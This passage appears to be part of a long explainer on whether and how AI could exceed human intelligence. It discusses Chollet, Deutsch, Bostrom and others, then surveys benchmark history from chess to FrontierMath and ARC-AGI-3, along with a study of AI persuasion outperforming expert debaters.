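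The speed of light may become a constraint sooner. reggieraye notes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that signals take longer to cross a computer as it gets bigger. Light travels 15 centimetres in half a nanosecond, which is one tick of a two-gigahertz clock, and takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth. A planet-sized computer would therefore have to do most of its processing locally and wait for results from distant parts. Hofman found the same conflict between size and delay in brains, but it begins to constrain computers at a vastly larger size.

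These physical limits leave ample room for more computing than a brain does, but they apply only to computing, and nobody has a formula for converting computing into intelligence. For some problems, much more computing helps very little. If the only way to make a plan is to check every combination of n yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Most real problems have some structure that allows a shortcut, and then success depends on finding it.

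### Is the ball already round?

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for testing how well machines handle unfamiliar problems, thinks AI could exceed human intelligence only slightly, in the sense of intelligence that matters most to him. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a post in which Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly spherical, further polishing makes little difference. Chollet thinks of intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and Towell reads him as believing that people are already close to it.

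The ratio comes from earlier work. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Leaving out several weights, his measure averages, over many tasks,

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

If two people start with the same knowledge and learn to solve equally unfamiliar problems, the one who needs far less practice is more intelligent. Knowing more or working faster doesn't raise the ratio of skill gained to practice.

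A game of twenty questions shows why such a ratio might have a maximum. Suppose you have to identify one of 1,024 equally likely objects by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so even a perfect player needs ten questions on average. A player who averages twelve is already close to perfect. More intelligence wouldn't get the average down to three, because three answers don't contain enough information.

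Chollet is right that a bound of this kind exists for any well-defined learning problem. The experiments that come closest to testing whether people are near it give mixed results. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch and by both together. When people used both senses, they weighted each roughly in proportion to its reliability and came close to the best possible accuracy, so people are near the bound for judgments like this.

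Ward Casscells and colleagues got a very different result in 1978, when they asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for the disease wrongly comes out positive in 5% of healthy people. How likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease? Among 1,000 people there will be about 50 false positives and one true positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%. The result shows highly educated people drawing a badly wrong conclusion from simple evidence in their own field, though it doesn't reveal a fixed limit on human reasoning, because people can learn to do this calculation.

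Towell cites Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as evidence for Chollet's view. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Towell says that people solve about 85% and AI systems far fewer. That comparison is out of date for the original set, on which OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in December 2024 using a very large amount of computing. The score alone doesn't refute Chollet, since the model had learned from vastly more data than any person sees, which counts against it in his ratio. But for the same reason, people's lead over earlier models was never evidence that people were near the maximum.

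Nobody has calculated Chollet's ratio for people and compared it with the highest possible value. Doing so would require measuring how much a person knows before starting a task, including innate knowledge.

Towell's main objection to Chollet is that human intelligence is near the limit only for the kinds of problem that mattered to our ancestors. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem supports him less than he suggests, because it gives equal weight to all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern to learn. Chollet could instead measure people against AIXI's method of prediction, which assumes that simple patterns are more likely and is optimal on that assumption. Towell's point about ancestry is better. People instantly recognise a friend's face, as our ancestors needed to, but struggle to multiply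 two four-digit numbers in their heads, although the multiplication takes far fewer steps on a computer.

Suppose Chollet is right anyway, and people learn 90% as much from each experience as any mind could. A perfect learner would then learn only 1.11 times as much as a person from the same experience. But if it had 1,000 times as much experience and kept learning at the same rate, it would learn about 1,100 times as much. Returns usually diminish, so the true figure would be lower, but the limit on efficiency would not cap how much it could learn in total.

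Chollet replies that people can get most of a machine's advantages from tools such as notebooks, databases and calculators. These tools help, but the person using them still has to do the rest of the thinking at human speed. *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), a response to an earlier essay by Chollet, argues that simulating a larger population of average people, and running it faster, would speed up scientific discovery. The simulated people would be no better than us at learning from a given experience.

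Most writers define superintelligence by what a system can do, not by how little experience it needed. If Chollet is right about the bound, a machine could still become superintelligent, but most of its lead would come from having more experience, time and memory than people, and very little from drawing better conclusions from the same evidence.

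## Would a superintelligence think differently, or only faster and with more memory?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, and only one of them requires better thinking than ours.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, according to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). If someone dropped a teacup, the half-second fall would seem to the emulation to last well over an hour.

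A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any person or organisation that exists today. A company staffed by a million AI engineers might be one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, says such a system is best at work that can be split into parts, and that its owner could improve it by adding members or organising them better. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used a narrower definition of superintelligence that excluded companies and the scientific community because they aren't single intellects, even though they can do things no individual can.

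A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer. It might look at a page of measurements and see a law of nature that people would never find, however long they looked. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, suggested that such advantages might matter more than speed and memory. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) doubted that speed by itself makes a program more intelligent. A bad chess player who thinks for a year will probably still misjudge the position.

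### Could a person understand anything a machine could?

David Deutsch, the physicist who proposed that computers can simulate any finite physical process, thinks that quality superintelligence is impossible. He gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that another computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
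2. People can overcome those limits, because they can use any technology that makes machines faster to make their own thinking faster.
3. If some idea needed special hardware that our brains lack, that hardware would also be a computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. Engineers could build a device that sent the same signals.
4. People are "universal explainers": their way of creating explanations can in principle reach any explanation there is.
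5. So a machine could never understand anything that a person couldn't, given enough time and memory.

Step 3 is Deutsch's answer to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees thinks extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we never could, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics.

A task that people could do in principle may still take them too long in practice. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's claim to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, when they differ enormously in speed and memory. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) suggests estimating how long an average person would need to learn a task, and counting it as impossible for people if the answer is more than 120 years. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would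 need almost 130,000 years to read them, or more than a thousand lives of 120 years.

Deutsch accepts that brains are slow and have limited memory, which is why he needs step 2. Patel doubts that people could expand their brains so easily. Even if they could, a machine might be far ahead of everyone until they had done so. Deutsch's conclusion therefore allows speed and collective superintelligence, and rules out only quality superintelligence.

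Step 1 also establishes less than it seems to. A commenter in the forum discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* says that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably calculate A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function with far too many digits for anyone to write out. He would still not understand the result. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would not understand the result either, just as Searle in his room does not understand Chinese.

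So the argument depends on step 4, and chimpanzees are a reason to doubt it. A chimpanzee sped up 10,000 times would do nearly six years of thinking in five hours, but it presumably still wouldn't discover any mathematics. Evolution has therefore produced at least one difference in thinking, between chimpanzees and humans, that extra time couldn't make up for.

Deutsch agrees that apes can't do what we do, but he attributes this to their software. He guesses that someone could install a human mind in an ape's brain by changing it neuron by neuron, because people never use all their memory at once. On his view, a creature either can create explanations or can't, and once it can, it can only gain speed and memory. Computers do work this way, since a universal computer can run any program that a later machine can.

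A universal computer, however, only has to run a program that somebody gives it, whereas a person has to come up with the explanation. Being able to hold any explanation doesn't give people a way to find it, and nobody has shown that the human way of finding explanations would eventually find them all. Looking for a counterexample won't settle the matter either because, as another commenter in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* notes, if there is something people can't think of, they can't offer it as an example.

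The comparison with chimpanzees also has a weakness, because human achievements depend on knowledge built up by many people. A person who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't discover calculus. Newton and Leibniz started from algebra and geometry that others had developed over two thousand years. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, argues that our ancestors became individually intelligent because they needed to model each other and plan together, which makes individual and collective intelligence hard to separate. But chimpanzees also live in groups and have never developed mathematics, so something about the individual brain must matter too.

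Patel pointed out to Deutsch that in one literacy survey, more than a fifth of American adults couldn't reliably do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that the obstacle was what they had learned and wanted to learn, and compared them to a friend who will never speak Mandarin because he doesn't want to take the lessons. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might unknowingly treat such twins alike because of some trait that researchers haven't identified. That is possible, but he had no evidence for it. The twin studies suggest that brains differ at least slightly in how well they find explanations. If they do, it would be surprising for the best human brain to be the best possible one.

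### Is the "super" only in the equipment?

Some critics of the word "superintelligence" similarly argued in 2026 that researchers define it by better equipment. The researchers list faster processing, a larger memory and instant sharing between copies as what would make a machine superintelligent. A crane lifts far more than a person can, but it performs the same operation. On this view, there is a fixed set of basic mental operations, and better hardware performs them faster without adding new ones.

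Even if the set of operations is fixed, they can be combined into a much better way of thinking. Suppose two programs alphabetize a million names by comparing them two at a time. One compares every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other sorts small groups and merges them into larger ones, which takes about 20 million. The second program needs 25,000 times fewer comparisons on the same computer, so its advantage comes from its method. Deutsch would say that a person can learn the better method, and in this case a person can, though someone had to find it first.

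Whether we call a superintelligence's thinking different or only faster doesn't change what it can do, but the distinction matters to anyone who has to check its work. If it only does familiar kinds of thinking faster, people could in principle follow its reasoning and recognise its mistakes, as they would a colleague's. This could be slow, because an hour of thought at 10,000 times human speed is five years of full-time work for a person, though checking an answer often takes much less time than finding it. If the machine's thinking were better in quality, five years might not be enough, and people could end up trusting results that nobody could assess.

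### Does intelligence have to be a single quantity?

Others object that "more intelligent than people" has no definite meaning. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *WIRED*, technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is made up of many kinds of thinking that can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects machines to surpass us in many kinds of thinking, but he doesn't expect any one machine to outdo us at everything. He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

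He gives two reasons why this will continue. The first is that every dimension has a limit, and we have no evidence that the limit isn't us. But a limit can be far above human ability. The speed of light, for example, is about 30 million times the speed of a good sprinter. His second reason is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. That is true if both have the same resources. But a computer with room to spare can store both a chess program and a route planner and use whichever it needs, and Yampolskiy expects advanced AI to combine many algorithms like this.

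The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and they argue that combining performance on countless different goals into one number requires arbitrary weights. Suppose a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at handling objects, and a person scores 40 and 60. With equal weights, the machine averages 55 and the person 50. If handling objects counts double, the machine averages 43 and the person 53.

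Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from ours. For example, an image classifier can mistake one object for another after a change to the photograph that is too small for people to notice. Critics took such errors as proof that the classifiers had learned nothing real, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to patterns that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that we lack it. They think that machines with some remaining weaknesses are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything.

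If the machine improves to 95 and 65, it is ahead of the person on both scores, so it wins under any weighting. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require the machine to be ahead at everything. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree that intelligence isn't one quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they say people are far ahead of chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and people. People don't beat chimpanzees at everything. In 2007 a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did, though the students had practised much less. That ability has no effect on whether people or chimpanzees decide what happens to the forest. A machine could likewise be worse than us at plumbing and still be ahead in science, planning and persuasion.

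Chilson and Schwitzgebel may therefore be right about the pattern of AI's abilities, but that offers little reassurance about the consequences. Their argument does count against strict definitions of superintelligence, which require AI to outperform humans at almost every task. If they are right, it would also be harder to tell when a machine has become dangerous, since people may be watching for a human-like mind that never appears.

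### What does the general factor in test scores show?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, a single factor accounts for (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the differences in scores. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, that is 46%, compared with 10% if the tests were unrelated. So Kelly goes too far when he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless on the grounds that intelligence has many dimensions. Human abilities also have many dimensions, and comparing people's overall ability still makes some sense.

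Pinker accepts that *g* applies to people, so the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why one couldn't imagine much more of it than any person has. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker answers by comparing *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine often has better suspension too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending it. He adds that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ, it would have existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall strings of digits far better than people. He thinks "superintelligence" is like "superpower", a bundle of abilities that people can imagine together but that no real mechanism would provide.

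Aaronson replied that people in the nineteenth century could have said the same about computers. They could have asked why one device would play music, order food, keep a diary and do difficult sums, yet one mechanism turned out to be able to do them all. He also asked what happens when machines can do everything important that we can do, much better than we can. Pinker answered that even one such task, such as driving, can be very hard. He thought that AI's successes came from engineering aimed at particular problems.

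Events since the 2022 exchange have favoured Aaronson on this point. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though they took a great deal of specialised engineering. Language models are the clearer case, because a single model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, and its developers didn't build a separate mechanism for each. Pinker's warning about *g* still holds. Test designers choose tasks that people can do, as Chollet pointed out, so a factor drawn from those tasks can't measure abilities that no person has. A high score may also mean less in a machine, because a machine can be good at IQ puzzles without the many other skills that go with them in people.

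Language models have something like a general factor. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single component accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. Models with more training tend to do better on all of them, much as Pinker's expensive cars have both better engines and better suspension. The benchmarks were mostly text, so this doesn't show that the same factor would extend to physical tasks such as folding laundry. But the finding makes it less likely that developers will have to work on each mental ability separately.

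### Can many copies add up to a superintelligence?

A company could also try to reach superintelligence by running many copies of a system no cleverer than a person. The 100,000 fast copies described earlier would do more than four million person-years of work in a year. Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence.

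Their case starts from human organisations. A research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could, partly because its members work at the same time and partly because they know different things. They remark that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food. AI systems might organise themselves through markets, using prices to match each one to the work it does best. They could also rely on central planning more than people can. If 100,000 workers each send a 100-word report, a human boss needs about four months of full-time reading to get through them. A model that reads 1.8 million words a minute needs less than six minutes, so the organisation could do without many of its middle managers.

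Copies help much less when the work has to happen in order. If 5% of a project must be done one step after another, and the copies can share the rest perfectly, the project can go at most 1/0.05 = 20 times faster, however many copies work on it. Running each copy ten times faster would speed up those steps too, which is one reason to prefer a mind ten times as fast to ten ordinary minds.

Coordination also uses computation, and can make a team of agents do worse than one agent. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues, from Google and MIT, compared single AI agents with small teams across 180 set-ups, giving both the same amount of computation. On financial analysis, where agents could investigate different questions separately, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did between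 39% and 70% worse. The agents used much of their computation on messages to each other. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of a task alone, which suggests that combining very capable agents may not help much. But these were small teams of 2025 models, and the results may not apply to a well-run organisation of thousands of agents.

A lack of diversity could be a more lasting problem. Suppose *n* copies each estimate the cost of a bridge, and their errors have variance σ² and correlate with each other at ρ. The variance of their average is

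σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the copies' errors are independent, a million copies do far better than ten. If the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, a million copies are about as accurate as ten independent estimators, because averaging doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Even different companies' models share many mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model would presumably do so even more often.

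Genewein and colleagues leave open how much smarter a group of near-identical systems can be than its members. They say specialisation in today's groups is often superficial, as when a developer tells one copy to act as a lawyer and another as an engineer, and that most of the gain comes from working in parallel. Developers could make copies more specialised by training them on different experience, then duplicating the specialists that turn out well. But copies can pool what they learn directly only while their connections still match. The more the copies differ, the more they have to explain things to each other, as people do.

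## How far past people have machines gone once they matched them?

Computers caught up with the best human players of draughts in 1994, chess in about 2006 and Go in 2017. These games give some evidence of how quickly machines pass through the range of human ability and how far beyond it they go.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* draws that range as a line. It starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other a little further on, and then continues a long way to the right. Yudkowsky places the two men close together because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from theirs far more than they differ from each other. They seem to mark the two ends of the scale of intelligence because in everyday life we deal only with other people. When the cognitive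 scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

The essay is about how much room there is for intelligence, but many readers also read its picture as a forecast of speed. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander spelled out that forecast in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex. If the two points are so close, AI might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. Alexander found the argument convincing until he saw the evidence Katja Grace had collected.

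### Decades in the human range

Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence about the future of AI. She and her colleague Rick Korzekwa worked out when programs reached beginner level and top human level in several tasks. The table gives their results and a poker result from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that AI Impacts inspired.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between | Afterwards |
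|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956–1961 | 1994 | 33–38 | Perfect play worked out in 2007 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | About 650 more rating points by 2020 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | A much stronger version within months |
| StarCraft (video game) | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | Not measured |
| Poker (limit hold 'em) | 1997 (above average) | 2015 | 18 | Practically unbeatable |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Slower gains up to 2020 |

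Chess has the best records, because players have Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, and the human record is 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the crossing from 1957, when a program played at around 800, to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and Garry Kasparov held the then human record of 2851. Kasparov had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall.

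Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while they were catching up with people. In the 14 years after 2006 they gained another 656, or 47 a year, so their progress hardly changed pace as they passed us. By the rating formula, the strongest human on record would score about two points in 100 games against the best program of 2020. These figures are rough, because the 1957 rating comes from a chart with no stated source and programs now earn their ratings against other programs.

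The evidence for Go is patchier. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes the early estimates as informed guesses, because programs seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings. The later dates are more certain. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In October, DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the one Ke Jie faced, a lead of about 360 Elo points.

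AlphaZero passed the human range in chess within hours. In 2017 DeepMind gave the program the rules and had it play against itself, starting with random moves, on about 5,000 specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours. AI Impacts estimates AlphaZero's final rating at just below 3500, based on a small chart with unclear labels.

The four hours cover a single training run and leave out the decades of work on chips and learning methods that made it possible. The 49 years track the best program available at each point, so they are the better guide to how much warning people would get if developers keep releasing slightly better systems every few months. The four hours would be the better guide if a single run could take a system from below the human level to far above it in general ability before anyone tested it. AlphaZero could also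 use the rules of chess to determine the result of every game immediately and without error, an advantage that few real tasks offer.

### Who counts as a beginner?

The result for photographs depends heavily on which people the programs are compared with. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five volunteers as its beginners, and they scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. Its expert was one annotator, who had practised on several hundred photographs and scored 94.9%. Neural networks passed the volunteers in 2012 and the annotator in 2015.

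*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats that same 5.1% as the error rate of an average person. It puts beginners at about twice that rate and superhuman performance at half of it. By these definitions, AI took two years to go from beginner to average and another two to become superhuman. AI's performance in 2015 therefore counts as superhuman in one account of the contest and average in the other.

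Human-level AI has to match a typical person, who can recognise a dog but barely plays chess, so the low starting point of 800 is about right for chess. Starting instead from the average rated player, at around 1500, would shorten the crossing by about 16 years at a steady 43 points a year.

Even then it would have taken more than 30 years, although all human brains have nearly the same design. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains how both can be true. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some go very fast and others barely move. One of the slow ones may need only an afternoon's work on a broken fuel tank, because it already contains nearly everything that makes a rocket car fast. An amateur whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour can't expect the same sudden improvement.

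People might differ in intelligence mainly because they carry different harmful mutations. New mutations arise in every generation, so some differences would remain even if the basic design were hard to improve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that we can learn very little about the pace of AI from the differences between people. Alexander thinks this doesn't explain why the human range looks so wide compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. He suggests that chess may use only a small part of the brain's capacity, much as a child whose powerful games computer runs only *Minecraft* could do sums only on a slow calculator built from *Minecraft* blocks.

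Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein, though he thinks it may not have reached the village idiot's level until OpenAI's 2024 models. His other claim, that there is a lot of room above the best humans, has held up well in board games.

### Faster crossings in 2025 and 2026

Recent general-purpose models have improved much faster on some tests than chess programs ever did. The research institute Epoch AI built and runs FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems. The hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%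 and calls it the most the test can measure.

The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. But even if 42% of Tier 4 was faulty and the best model of 2025 had the right answer to every faulty problem, it would still have scored under 50%, so most of the rise is real.

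There is no human score for Tier 4 as a whole. The nearest comparison is a 2025 contest in which eight teams of mathematicians and strong students spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from the easier tiers. The average team solved about 19%. Astra's breadth is therefore probably beyond any individual mathematician's. But somebody had to solve each problem before Epoch could mark the answers, so only new discoveries, not a score on a test like this, could show that a machine has surpassed mathematicians as a group.

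ARC-AGI-3 has a much better human baseline. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player what the buttons do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players couldn't rely on what they already knew. For each level, the score compares the number of actions that people needed with the number the AI needed:

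score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If people take 20 actions and the AI takes 40, the AI gets (20 ÷ 40)², or 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also notes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

About 500 members of the public tried the games. The human figure for each level is the median among those who finished it. At least one person solved each game, though not everyone solved them all. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The designers wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for real innovation were still well out of reach.

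In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model, each with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and with that harness it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

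The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The higher figure has some merit for a comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Either way, the gain since March is very large. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that an AI able to solve the games would still need many more actions than a person.

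### What lies behind the lead in persuasion?

Persuasion is less like a game. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far their opinions moved, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

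| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 13.9 |

The expert debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After accounting for chance, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI. Its lead over the coached debaters was nearly as large as their lead over random members of the public.

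The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI was therefore superhuman at the task mainly because it could supply more material in the same time. In Bostrom's terms, this looks like an advantage in speed, with little sign of better thinking. Korzekwa (2020) raises a similar issue about StarCraft, where a program compares less well with professionals if it can't give commands faster than a person can.

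In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. All the conversations were written exchanges between strangers, and the participants had signed up for paid surveys. A politician speaking to voters in person, or a doctor writing to a patient she has known for years, might do better than these experts did.

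### Tasks on which machines stalled

Flawed scoring can also make machines seem to stop near the human level. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet are wrong, so a program that named every object correctly would lose marks for some right answers. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an analysis of one 2016 program's apparent mistakes, which found that only 43% were real errors by the program. In other cases the label was wrong or the program had chosen a near-synonym, such as "monitor" for "desktop computer".

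Researchers often score medical AI programs against experts' judgments. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye, and researchers usually treat the pooled opinion of several specialists as the correct diagnosis. If the specialists are wrong about five photographs in every 100, a perfect system will score 95%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that programs started just below the level of individual experts and took around ten years to reach that level.

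A program that learned from one hospital's cameras and patients may also do worse elsewhere. Retinal Physician, a publication for eye specialists, describes a 2021 comparison of seven programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. The comparison is too old to show what current general-purpose models could do.

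Other scores stop rising because they have a maximum. In draughts, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Grace ends her account in 2007, when researchers worked out how to guarantee a draw. ARC-AGI-3 gives at most 115% of the normal credit for a level, and an AI earns that by using 7% fewer actions than the median person. With OpenAI's features, Astra used about 52% fewer on average. Without the cap, a level where it used 52% fewer would earn more than 400%, so a score near the top of such a test can hide a large lead.

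Physical skill is a more genuine case of slow progress. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates machines below people at handling objects, except in specific tasks. AI Impacts cites a robotics researcher's guess that in 20 years robots had covered less than 1% of the remaining distance to human-level grasping. Both assessments are several years old and robots have improved since, but the reasons for the slow pace remain. The internet contains trillions of words but very little information about physical details such as how hard to grip a wet glass. A robot also has to practise in real time and breaks things when it fails, unless its makers can simulate friction and soft materials well enough to train it on a computer.

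Progress can also resume after a stall. In 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and best human drivers. The cars had quick reflexes and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice and with animals running into the road. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs many of today's driverless taxis, reported that its cars had roughly 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The figure comes from the company itself, and its cars operate only in areas it has chosen.

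Long, loosely defined work, such as running a small business, is also hard for machines because it gives them few clear results to learn from. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models do best where they already have the relevant knowledge and can check exactly whether an answer is right. A chess program can play millions of games and get a clear result from each, whereas a year of running a shop produces one set of accounts, which partly reflects luck. Models can finish longer tasks than they used to, but training them on year-long projects the way chess programs are trained on games would take far too long.

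### From single tasks to general ability

These cases are a biased sample of human skills. Alexander wondered why machines that are far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others so often end up within the human range overall. One of his readers answered that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance. Nobody holds a contest to see whether a computer can beat an accountant at adding up a spreadsheet or a politician at charming a room full of people. A list of contests therefore leaves out both the skills at which machines overtook us almost at once and those at which they are still far behind.

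Passing people at one task also used to be no evidence of ability at any other. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts, and AlphaZero needed separate training for each game. The recent results are better evidence of general ability, because Astra did well at both research mathematics and unfamiliar puzzle games, and the models in the persuasion experiments were ordinary commercial models told to persuade. But ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects progress to be slow, says that substantial generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. Astra's success at new games doesn't yet show that kind of generalisation.

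A low score can also mislead. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these puzzles after solving a famous open problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning. Part of its poor performance had come from losing that reasoning, which its developers could fix without retraining it.

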